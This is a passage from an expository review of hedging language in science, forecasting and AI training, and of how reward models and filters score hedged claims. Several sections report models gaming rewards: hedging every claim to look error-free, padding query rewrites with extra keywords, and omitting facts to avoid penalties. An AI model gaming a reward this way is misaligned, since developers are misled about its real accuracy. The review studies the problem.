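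Forecasting researchers object to hedges for a different reason, which is that they can make a forecast impossible to test. This would be a problem even if hedged claims were right as often as unhedged ones. Suppose an analyst writes that a government "could" fall this year. The analyst can take credit if it falls, but the sentence is still true if it survives, because governments that could have fallen often don't. Since no outcome counts against the forecast, readers can't use it to judge how good the analyst is.

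More committal phrases have a similar problem because readers interpret them differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an excerpt from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* on a site run by Wharton. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked workshop participants about "fair chance", the phrase an adviser used about the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

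Such a range lets a forecaster choose the meaning after the fact. If an event really has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who states 60% gets an expected Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.24. A second forecaster says "fair chance" and later explains that it meant 75% if the event happened and 15% if it didn't. That forecaster's expected score is 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.15², or about 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster appears far more skilled despite knowing only as much as the first. The second forecaster need not be dishonest. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) expect hindsight to make people remember "fair chance" as a low probability when the event failed to occur and as a high one when it did.

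Vague forecasts also reduce the pressure to think carefully. bobmorris.biz's *The Power of Precise Predictions*, a repost of an op-ed, argues that a prediction nobody can disprove poses no risk to its author's reputation, and that this lack of accountability encourages overconfidence and more extreme predictions. If so, a writer can use "could" to avoid being proved wrong while becoming more overconfident, and a filter that doesn't penalize hedges protects that writer. Vague wording also makes old forecasts harder to learn from. It was one of the obstacles Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, faced when it tried to judge past long-range forecasts.

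This is a good argument against bare "could" and "might", but a weaker one for flat claims, partly because a single outcome can't refute a numerical forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain, either. Only a series of forecasts can be scored, and Lehner's team showed that this can be done with verbal forecasts too. They extracted 237 forecast events from 14 documents about political affairs by the private intelligence firm Stratfor, the publisher Jane's and the US intelligence community. Experienced readers set aside their own opinions and estimated the probability each document implied for each event. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened and settled 187 cases. The forecasts differed from perfect calibration by about 11 percentage points on average, close to what earlier studies had found for experts who gave numbers. The method is somewhat imprecise,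 since two readers' average probabilities were nine points apart, but it is too strong to call most hedged forecasts "unscorable".

The event itself can also be vague. One Stratfor forecast was that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Removing "likely" would make this forecast no easier to check, because people could still disagree about whether a negotiated settlement counts as backing down. In Lehner's study, when two raters both gave a verdict on whether an event had occurred, they disagreed 21% of the time. A penalty on hedge words wouldn't catch this kind of vagueness. The forecasters' remedy is to define the event and state a probability, or at least to use a chart that ties each phrase to numbers, such as Kent's, which Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes. That remedy doesn't support a filter that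 simply prefers "X causes Y" to "X may cause Y".

### Systems that learn to hedge everything

A human writer who hedges every sentence bores people and loses readers. A model in training has no such worry unless its reward includes one. Suppose it earns one point for a true flat claim, loses one for a false flat claim, and gets a fixed credit *h* for a hedged claim whether or not it is true. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, then stating it flatly earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Hedging therefore pays better whenever

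*p* < (1 + *h*) / 2

At *h* = 0.8, the model hedges everything it is less than 90% sure of. At *h* = 1, when hedged claims get full credit, it hedges every claim it is not certain of. Its text then doesn't show which claims are solid, and a developer who counted false statements would see a nearly perfect record. A penalty lowers *h* and makes plain statements worthwhile again. But if *h* falls to zero, the model will plainly state anything it considers more likely than not, so the size of the penalty determines how much overclaiming the reward encourages.

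The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the image-captioning method mentioned earlier, targets this kind of gaming. An AI judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and deducts for errors. A model could lower its error count by writing "possibly a bicycle" or "a red or orange awning" where the image clearly shows what is there. The judge's instructions treat such phrases as errors when the image is clear. On top of that, a simple word search counts hedges and adjusts the finished reward *R*:

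new reward = *R* × exp(−0.1 × max(0, *n* − *q*))

Here *n* is the number of hedges found and *q* is the number allowed without penalty, one per 90 words. Each hedge beyond the quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 270-word caption with eight hedges is five over its quota of three, so its reward is multiplied by about 0.607, a loss of nearly 40%. The quota leaves room for occasional real uncertainty. The researchers chose the value 0.1 by judgment and did not tune it separately.

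As intended, the penalty reduced hedging expressions from 1.75% to 0.89% of the words in the trained model's captions, or from about three and a half to fewer than two in a 200-word caption. On 160 test images, false details per caption hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it), and neither did missing facts (0.76 and 0.80). If most of the deleted hedges had marked honest doubt, dropping them should have produced more false details, so this is some evidence that many were evasive. On a larger set of 3,000 images, though, the captions had slightly more extra errors relative to the reference captions with the penalty (0.68) than without it (0.52).

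*CoRe* (2026) describes a related habit in a language model trained to rewrite queries for a video search engine. The model learned to append clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model that supplied its reward gave slightly higher scores to text with more matching keywords. These clauses did not express doubt, so they are not hedges as defined here, but the incentive is similar. The researchers fixed the problem by penalizing rewrites that were too long or that hit the length limit, without counting hedge words.

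Besides hedging, a model can avoid errors by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested training with a judge that gave each caption a single overall score and was instructed to penalize strategic hedging. The trained model made fewer false statements, partly by writing shorter captions and leaving out more of what the image showed. A model that can't hedge without a penalty may omit facts instead, and a developer needs a separate measure of missing facts to notice.

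### Keeping the warning

If researchers write less confidently about weak studies, readers can use their wording as a warning. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that less confident language in studies that failed to replicate "may highlight some truthfulness". Six papers in their sample contained both a study that replicated and one that did not, so the two could be compared within the same article. Of 62 features of the text, 26 differed noticeably between the two kinds of study, and 20 of those differed in the same direction as in the full sample. The failed studies also had higher p values and smaller effects, so their authors had visible reasons to be less sure. Six papers are too few for a statistical test, but the pattern is what one would expect if authors let their doubts show.

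Expert readers may already pick up these signals. For 99 of the studies, researchers had bet in prediction markets on the replication's outcome beforehand. The market prices correlated at 0.51 with predictions from metadata and at 0.61 with predictions that also used the text, which suggests the bettors were responding to something in the writing. A filter that removed tentative studies would also remove this warning.

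A developer who wants fewer false findings can also use metadata, such as sample sizes and p values. In Herzenstein's data, metadata predicted replication about as well as the summary of word use did (AUCs of 0.696 and 0.703, respectively), and metadata is harder to improve by rephrasing a sentence. But most web pages have no such metadata, so a filter may have little to use except the words.

The replication results also concern accuracy, but the argument about overconfident sources is about calibration. Dropping hedged claims widens the gap between confidence and accuracy when those claims are less overconfident than flat ones. Suppose half of the 299 studies were hedged and half flat, and that 34% of the hedged ones and 50% of the flat ones replicated, which gives the actual total of 42%. If readers are 60% confident in the hedged studies and 90% confident in the flat ones, the gaps are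 26 and 40 points. Dropping the hedged studies then raises accuracy from 42% to 50% but widens the overall gap from 33 points to 40. If readers are instead 80% confident in the hedged studies, the gap for those studies is 46 points, and dropping them narrows the overall gap from 43 points to 40. Herzenstein's figures are consistent with both cases because they show which studies replicated but not how much confidence the hedged wording conveyed.

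The forecasts in the documents that Lehner and colleagues scored were reasonably well calibrated but looked poor by one common measure of error. The average distance between the probability and the outcome was 0.36, when answering 50% every time would give 0.50. This is because analysts skip obvious questions, so most of their forecasts fall in the uncertain middle. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75% forecasts would have an average error of about 0.37. A filter that ranked sources by this error would penalize analysts for taking on hard questions.

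The same data allow a rough check on what a filter for confident wording would have done. Readers placed 51 forecasts in the most confident group, at about 90%, and 41 of those events happened. Keeping only that group would have raised the share of events that happened from 61% to 80%. Readers would have been about ten points overconfident, which is no improvement on the average error of 11 points across all levels of confidence. That average ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the discarded forecasts were overconfident or underconfident.

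Evidence from scientific writing tends to count against the penalty. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far a paper's claims go beyond the evidence given for them. The more a claim overstated its evidence, the more it tended to use words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely". The argument about overconfident sources predicts this link between confident wording and overclaiming. But part of the link is probably built in, since adding "completely" to a claim is itself a way of overstating it.

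### What a count of hedges misses

The same hedge can be evasive or honest. "Possibly a bicycle" is evasive if the bicycle is in plain view and accurate if it is a blur behind a fence. The *ClaimDiff-RL* judge sees the image, and its instructions allow ambiguity when the image is unclear. The word search doesn't use the image, so it counts both uses alike. It also counts "about" and "roughly", which often make a number more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a model may learn to hedge in ways the search doesn't recognize.

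The reward formula can penalize an honest hedge more than a guess. In the version that compares a caption's errors with the reference's, a caption with an equal weight of errors gets 0.5. Suppose the judge finds ten differences. One additional major falsehood lowers the reward to 0.45, and one hedge beyond the quota also lowers it to about 0.45. If the quota is used up and a distant shape has an even chance of being a dog, stating that it is a dog lowers the reward by 0.025 on average, about half as much as hedging, so the formula favors the guess. The quota keeps this from happening often in captions of clear photographs, but a caption for a foggy street or a medical scan could need far more than one hedge per 90 words.

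Counting hedge words also misses doubt that writers express in other ways. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared the number of hedges in sentences about scientific findings with ratings of how certain the sentences sounded. The correlation was only moderate, at 0.55, so hedge counts accounted for about 30% of the variation. One of their examples is a statement that further research is necessary to understand whether a relationship is causal. It contains no hedges by their count, so a filter that penalized hedge words would not penalize it, even though it leaves the main question open.

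## The argument that hedge words mean too many things to be scored

A count of hedge words also includes hedges that express no doubt. Researchers who are sure of their classification may still write "We suggest a new way to classify these cases" to be polite. People who hold the third position conclude that a filter should neither penalize nor reward hedges. They expect a hedging score to depend so much on a text's field, genre, language and date that it indicates little about the evidence behind the claims.

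### Why researchers hedge

Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, gives three reasons why academics hedge, based on counts of hedges in research articles and interviews with people who write such articles.

Researchers hedge partly to be precise about how much they know, writing "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y". In one of Hyland's examples, a biology article says that the inflation of fungal threads as they bend "may cause a redistribution of the network" of narrower threads. This hedge carries information about the evidence by showing that the authors inferred the effect but have not established it.

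Researchers also hedge to protect themselves in case they are wrong. A business article says "it appears that sponsorship may generate higher levels of awareness". The phrase "it appears" doesn't attribute the judgment to anyone in particular, so the authors have less to lose if the claim fails. Such hedges carry some information about the evidence, since Hyland finds that scientists use them when samples are small or results preliminary. But they probably also depend on how much a mistake would harm the writer. Two researchers with the same data might hedge differently if only one has a permanent job.

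Finally, hedges leave room for readers to disagree. A marketing article includes the sentence, "We suggest that antecedent variables can be conceptualized as comprising three distinct levels." No experiment could disprove this proposal for sorting variables. "We suggest" presents it as one option colleagues can reject, and conveys almost nothing about evidence. According to Hyland, a flat assertion here could offend readers by implying that their judgment isn't needed.

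The word "may" appears in both the fungus sentence and the sponsorship sentence, so a list of words can't distinguish hedges that add precision from hedges that protect the writer. Hyland calls it "hazardous" to assign a function to any given form and says a single motive is often impossible to identify. A classifier that uses whole sentences might do better than a list, but it would need training examples labeled by function, and people would often disagree about the labels.

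### Fields and genres

Hyland counted 4,787 hedges in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, an average of 14.6 per 1,000 words. The most common were "may", "would" and "possible". Marketing articles had more than twice as many per 1,000 words as physics articles.

A filter with a single threshold would treat these fields very differently. Suppose it rejects any 1,000-word passage with more than 15 hedges, which is just above the average. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how many passages each field would lose if the number of hedges per passage varied randomly around the field's average (a Poisson distribution).

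| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words (Hyland) | Estimated share of passages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 84% |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 75% |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 71% |
| Biology | 13.6 | 29% |
| Sociology | 13.3 | 26% |
| Mechanical engineering | 9.6 | 4% |
| Physics | 9.6 | 4% |
| Electrical engineering | 8.2 | 1% |

Real hedges cluster in some passages, which would make the contrast less extreme, but the filter would still remove much more marketing and philosophy than physics. The marketing passages it kept would be the most assertive in the field.

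Some of this difference may be deserved. Hyland notes that researchers who study people have less control over their variables and fewer results that settle a question, which is a reason to trust their claims less. But they also write for more varied readers, who share fewer assumptions and need more persuading. A penalty applies equally to hedging caused by weaker evidence and hedging caused by the audience. Philosophers hedge nearly as much as marketing researchers, even though most philosophy articles report no data.

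How much a text hedges depends at least as much on its genre as on its field. Across three disciplines, Hyland found almost three times as many hedges in research articles as in university textbooks. Other linguists have found more hedging in editorials and review articles than in research papers and medical case reports. Hedging also varies within a paper, since the methods section reports what the researchers did and the discussion section interprets what they found. A filter that scored passages separately could therefore keep a paper's description of its methods but remove the paragraph on their limitations.

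Preferring textbooks is reasonable where they describe settled knowledge. Hyland quotes a biology textbook that explains how cells make proteins without hedging, and no hedge is needed. But an applied linguistics textbook also states without hedging that discussing drafts with classmates will "promote cognitive conflict" and help students see how their writing affects others. Such effects are much harder to establish, so the lack of hedging here reflects the genre more than the evidence.

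### Periods and languages

In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) tracked hedges in *Science* research articles from 1997 to 2021. They searched more than 2,600 articles for about 50 terms, such as "could", "appear to" and "approximately", according to OncoDaily's *Bold Claims and Lost Nuances* (2023). OncoDaily reports that the rate fell from 115.8 per 10,000 words in 1997 to 67.42 in 2021, a drop of about 42%.

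A filter that allowed ten hedges per 1,000 words would therefore reject the average 1997 article and accept the average 2021 one. Whether that would be right depends on why hedging declined. Yao and colleagues suspect that authors hedge less to promote their work, because positive wording became more common over the same period. That is weak evidence, since any two steady trends over the same years will correlate.

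Valda Vinson, the executive editor of *Science*, offered other explanations for the decline in hedging. Editors have asked authors for more supporting information, so newer claims may need fewer hedges. Scientific style has also become less formal. And *Science* once reserved the Research Article format for a few landmark papers, which may have been especially likely to hedge, but later used it for many more. Only the first of these explanations would justify preferring the newer articles, and Wei, who co-wrote the study, said that the study doesn't show what caused the decline.

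The trend extends beyond one journal. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes a study of English-language abstracts in which almost one word in 100 was a hedge in the 1950s. The rate has since nearly halved.

Hedging works differently across languages, so a list of English hedge words doesn't translate well. Terranova and colleagues, reviewing earlier linguistic research, note that Japanese speakers often soften a statement with a particle at the end of the sentence, while English and French speakers rely on modal verbs and adverbs. Yao and Sun, in *Hedging use in Spanish academic writing*, suggest that differences in how writers hedge may come from their cultural background and command of the language. If so, a hedging penalty would partly score second-language writers on their fluency.

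### What readers hear in "likely" and "possible"

Even when a hedge sincerely reports doubt, readers disagree about how much doubt it expresses. Sherman Kent found this with the phrase "serious possibility", and later research has found the same with far more phrases and readers.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence. Online workers rated from 0 to 100 how confident 10,000 of these answers sounded, with five ratings for each. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for the same level. This left about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 answers kept three or more. Much of the loss came from carelessness, since some workers gave 100 to refusals to answer. But the researchers accept that a reasonable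 person could take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. A filter that dropped claims below 50% confidence would keep that sentence if it were read as 70% and discard it if it were read as 30%.

Terranova and colleagues found that some of the confidence ranges they collected for the same phrase did not overlap. Italian speakers' ranges averaged about eight points higher than English speakers' for sets of phrases chosen to cover the same four levels of confidence. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the strongest phrases than speakers of the other six languages did. The differences between languages were smallest for moderately confident phrases, so a score calibrated on English readers would probably transfer best to other languages for those phrases.

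These disagreements weaken any rule that assigns a fixed number to a word. But the words still have meaning, since nearly everyone hears less confidence in "possibly" than in "almost certainly". A rule that only ranked such phrases by confidence would avoid part of the problem.

### Whether models' hedges track accuracy

Language models could in principle use hedges more consistently than people do. If a model regularly said "perhaps" about claims that were usually right, the word would still be useful to readers who had learned that pattern.

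Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with a measure they call marker confidence. Despite its name, it is a measure of accuracy:

marker confidence = correct answers containing the marker / all answers containing the marker

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 40 answers to a set of questions and 30 of those answers are correct, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 75% for that model and those questions. Calculating this requires no assumption about how people read the phrase.

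The team calculated it for seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on seven datasets that ranged from school mathematics to medical and legal questions. They then used each marker's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on another. The expected calibration error averaged about 8 percentage points when both sets came from the same dataset and about 18 when they came from different ones, so a phrase that accompanies reliable answers in mathematics may not do so in medicine.

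The order of the markers also changed between datasets. The rank correlation averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the order was always the same. Marker confidence mostly rose and fell with a model's overall accuracy on a dataset (an average correlation of 0.76), so a marker's accuracy depended heavily on how hard the questions were. Stronger models were more consistent, though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

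Within a single dataset, markers did carry some information. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of about 20% of the average. Chance variation among rare markers inflates that figure, and it fell to 12% when Liu and colleagues counted only markers that a model had used at least 100 times. At an average accuracy of 70%, that is a standard deviation of about 8.4 percentage points.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They replaced accuracy with an estimate of the model's own confidence. They asked the model the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted a sentence in the original. If two of ten did, they put the model's confidence in that sentence at 80%. They call the average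 over all sentences with a given marker "marker internal confidence". Because this measures consistency, a model that repeats the same mistake every time still scores high.

The markers' average error was again higher across datasets (12 to 29 points, depending on the model) than within them (8 to 16 points). When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the ranking of markers looked much more stable than in the earlier study, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they excluded it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and it fell similarly for most other models.

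Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it chooses. This supports the third position against scales that score "perhaps" and "probably" differently, but less so against a penalty that treats all hedges alike. Liu and Cohan also found that wrong answers tended to contain markers associated with lower internal confidence.

The same model's hedges can be nearly useless or fairly informative, depending on its instructions. Tao and colleagues used the AUC to measure how often a correct answer sounded more confident than a wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. When ten models answered short factual questions without special instructions, the average was about 0.56. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised it to about 0.68. The gain was large for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 0.62 to 0.82) and small for GPT-5 (from 0.50 to 0.53). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.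 A filter that scores text from the web seldom has access to the instructions the model was given.

Asking models for numbers, as forecasters recommend for people, doesn't reliably solve the problem. Terranova and colleagues found that models' stated percentages on multiple-choice questions were less well calibrated than their hedges. The models' internal probabilities for each answer option were better calibrated than either, but readers don't see them.

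### Performed and sincere hesitancy

Some hedging may be only stylistic. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine epistemic markers, which tie a claim to some basis in evidence, from performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without identifying what is uncertain. A sentence that begins "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" and then names one type of memory uses genuine markers, because it indicates a source and limits the claim. A sentence that merely calls a question deeply complex would be performed hesitancy.

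Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human writers, whose texts came from magazines and websites, had no such instructions.

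The distinction would help a filter penalize performed hesitancy without penalizing honest doubt. But Bakhshi's scheme sorts wording, and sincerity depends on what the writer knows. The scheme counts modal verbs such as "may" as genuine, although a person or a model can write "may" out of habit. A filter that counts ordinary hedge words would do even worse, because it would penalize "may" in the sentence about sleep and miss "this is a deeply complex question", which contains no hedge word.

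### Whether an ambiguous signal is still useful

Defenders of a penalty can accept that hedge words are ambiguous and reply that they are still informative. Suppose half of all hedges are polite and half express real doubt. If 90% of the politely hedged claims are true and 60% of the doubtful ones are, 75% of hedged claims are true overall. If 90% of unhedged claims are true, a filter that prefers them will raise accuracy, even though half of the hedged claims it rejects are just as likely to be true.

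The reply is right about accuracy, but polite hedges make the calibration problem worse. Readers who treat every hedged claim as 60% likely to be true will be underconfident if 75% of those claims are true. In the earlier worked example, dropping the hedged claims widened the overconfidence gap from 7.5 points to 10. If 75% of those claims had been true, the gap would have started at 3.75 points and still widened to 10.

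An average can also mislead when it combines different fields. For example, two fields might each have 100 claims. In field A, 20 claims are hedged, and 90% of claims are true whether hedged or not. In field B, 60 are hedged, and 50% are true whether hedged or not. Across both fields, 60% of the hedged claims and 77% of the unhedged ones are true, so hedging appears to predict error even though it doesn't within either field. A penalty on hedging would only favor field A, which a developer could do more accurately by scoring the field directly.

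To answer the objection, supporters of the third position would need to show that this happens in real text, using claims with known outcomes compared within the same field, genre, language and period. If hedged claims were true as often as unhedged ones, or more often in some fields and less often in others, the average would be a poor basis for a penalty. If hedged claims were less often true in nearly every group, the objection would stand. The cross-dataset tests on language models come close to this design, and their results are mixed. Individual markers transfer poorly across datasets, but the difference between hedging and not hedging holds up better.

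For human research, two comparisons described earlier suggest that tentative wording carries some signal. Herzenstein's replication study controlled for field, and Dehdarirad and Schirone's retraction study matched papers by journal, year and topic. Both still linked less certain wording to worse outcomes, though the associations are small. They are evidence against the claim that tentative wording is pure noise, but they would justify at most a slight adjustment to a score, not a threshold that removes most of a field.

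## How reward models, human raters and AI judges score hedged answers

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so a hedge can only raise or lower that score. Several teams have scored the same answer with and without a hedge, and most found that the hedge lowered the score, sometimes below that of a wrong answer. The size of the effect depends on who or what does the scoring and on whether they can check the facts. In one case, training on an AI judge's preferences made a model hedge more.

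### From preferences to a reward score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for training a reward model on pairs of answers. For each pair, training tries to minimize

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 amounts to a prediction that raters will pick either answer equally often. A difference of 1 predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. The formula doesn't ask why raters chose an answer. If they reject hedged answers slightly more often, the model can reduce its loss by giving hedges slightly lower scores.

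Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a response, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with boosters (expressions of certainty) 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. Taken literally, the 5.9-point difference between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

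The raters' actual choices were much closer to even. In the four datasets behind this reward model, one of them synthetic, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. If that means they chose the hedged text 91 times for every 100 times they chose the plain one, the formula gives a difference of ln(100/91), or about 0.09 points. The measured difference was about 60 times as large. The test may explain part of this gap, because "I'm not sure" with no city after it looks much like a refusal, which raters have good reason to reject.

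Even a difference of 0.09 can grow when a chatbot trains on the scores. Developers usually have the chatbot maximize its reward minus a charge for drifting away from its original behavior, and a number β sets the size of the charge. If hedged and plain answers are otherwise equal and their scores differ by *d*, the best solution to this problem is

new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−*d*/β)

Suppose the chatbot hedges half of its answers before training. If *d* is 0.094, it will hedge about 13% of them after training with β at 0.05, and fewer than 1% with β at 0.02. The raters would still choose the hedged answer 48% of the time. Training greatly amplifies their slight preference because it teaches the chatbot to maximize the score, not to match how often raters choose each kind of answer.

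The language models that Zhou and colleagues examined fit this account. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the versions without preference training produced more hedges than boosters, and the reverse was true of the versions with it. The versions may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Five reward models and four kinds of answer

The OpenAssistant model is old, and the openings it scored contained no answers. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, fixes both problems. The researchers tested five reward models: the OpenAssistant model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and three from the Skywork series, one of which then led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The test used more than 27,000 questions from four collections, including grade-school mathematics and exams in 57 subjects.

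For each question, the team compared correct and wrong answers, stated flatly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The ideal ranking described earlier is

correct and flat ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and flat

The table shows how often each model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one stated without hedging, averaged over the four collections. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the result after the correction described below.

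| Reward model | Correct answer flat | Correct answer hedged | Correct answer hedged, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 59.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 74.2% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 72.2% |

The five models lost 22.6 points on average. When the correct answer was hedged, three of them did worse than chance and the other two barely beat it. The OpenAssistant model lost the least, but it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even without hedging. Skywork Llama 8B, which leads the public ranking, lost 27 points, so a high rank does not protect against this bias.

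The models favored unhedged wrong answers over hedged ones most strongly on the mathematics questions, where Skywork Llama 8B gave the hedged answer the higher score less than 1% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question collection was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

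On the exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the unhedged version of a correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. A penalty for hedging might make sense if it were smaller on questions that are hard for the reward model, where there is less reason to trust a confident answer, but here the preference for unhedged answers was nearly as frequent when the model had ranked them wrongly.

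These results are strong evidence about how "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a short answer affects its score, but weaker evidence about "may" in the middle of a scientific claim. Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure" but don't think less of those who give a probability, so the test may have used one of the least popular ways to express doubt.

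### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. Before a reward model calculates its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found the average point for hedged answers and the average point for the same answers stated flatly. The direction from one average to the other is an estimate of how the model represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the point for each new answer:

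corrected point = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *h* is the original point, *p* is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and *p* · *h* measures how far the point extends in that direction.

Suppose a model represents each answer with two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for correctness, and the score is the second minus twice the first. A correct, unhedged answer at (0, 4) scores 4. The same answer with a hedge, at (3, 4), scores −2, which is lower than the score of 1 for a wrong, unhedged answer at (0, 1). Removing the hedging direction sets the first number to zero, so the hedged answer scores 4 and ranks above the wrong one. In a real model, hedging and correctness may overlap, and removing one can then erase part of the other.

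That seems to have happened very little here. After the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also came to penalize hedging less where their own rankings were unreliable. On the exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B now scored the unhedged version of a correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 34% of the time when it had not.

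The correction removes most of the penalty but doesn't reliably reward honest doubt. The corrected models scored a hedged wrong answer above a wrong answer stated without hedging between 44% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, while an ideal model would always do so. The correction also worked on answers more varied than the phrase used to build it. Where the original and corrected models disagreed on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 judged the corrected models' choices to sound less certain, though this doesn't show that those answers were better. The study didn't examine how much of the bias a chatbot learns when it trains on these scores.

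### Confidence stated as a number

If reward models penalize only certain phrases, a writer could avoid the penalty by stating confidence as a number. Leng and colleagues tested a version of this with two reward models. Their prompt said that answers would include a confidence score from 0 to 10, and they attached random scores to answers from a standard test set. Both models consistently rated an answer higher with a high confidence score (7 to 10) than with a low one (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. When the better of two answers had a low score and the worse had a high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

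So replacing words with numbers didn't remove the penalty in this test. "Confidence: 2" after an answer suggests that the answer is probably wrong, though, and Leng and colleagues did not test statements such as "there is a 60% chance that X causes Y," which can be accurate and useful.

The same team asked two language models and their preference-trained versions to rate their own confidence on common-sense questions. The original models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave high ones. Calibration was better when the team trained with a reward model adjusted to match confidence with answer quality than in otherwise similar training with the unadjusted one, so the reward model is a likely cause of the overconfidence.

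Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded which label the reward model preferred after the correct answer, and whether the model had picked that answer. If the preferred label closely tracked the model's accuracy, the correlation would be close to 1. The highest correlation among the five models was 0.35, and the OpenAssistant model's was near zero.

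Removing the directions for the three labels at full strength raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39. The same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, whose preferences were more informative to begin with. At half strength, the correction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. A developer who applies such a correction without measuring its effect could therefore make calibration worse.

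### Whether hedged answers are wrong more often

Lower scores for hedged answers are easier to defend if those answers are usually wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports how often language models hedge when nobody asks them to express doubt. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

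Hedging is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Penalizing hedges could therefore help a reward model score answers it can't check, but only slightly, and a scorer that relied on hedges would miss most of the errors.

These figures also allow a rough test of the argument about overconfidence. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that readers give flat answers a 90% chance of being right and hedged answers 60%. Flat answers were right 60% of the time, a gap of 30 points, and hedged answers 36%, a gap of 24. The rates imply that about 17% of all answers were hedged, so removing those would widen the overall gap by 0.17 × 6, or about one point. If readers instead gave hedged answers a 70% chance, removing them would narrow the gap by less than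 a point. On this evidence, removing hedged answers would improve accuracy and hardly change overconfidence, because most of the overconfidence is already in the flat answers.

The models also rarely pointed out when a question lacked a detail needed to identify its subject. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail before answering in only 27 of 471 attempts at such questions. One would expect this from models trained to avoid hedging, but the study didn't compare models before and after preference training.

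### What human raters do

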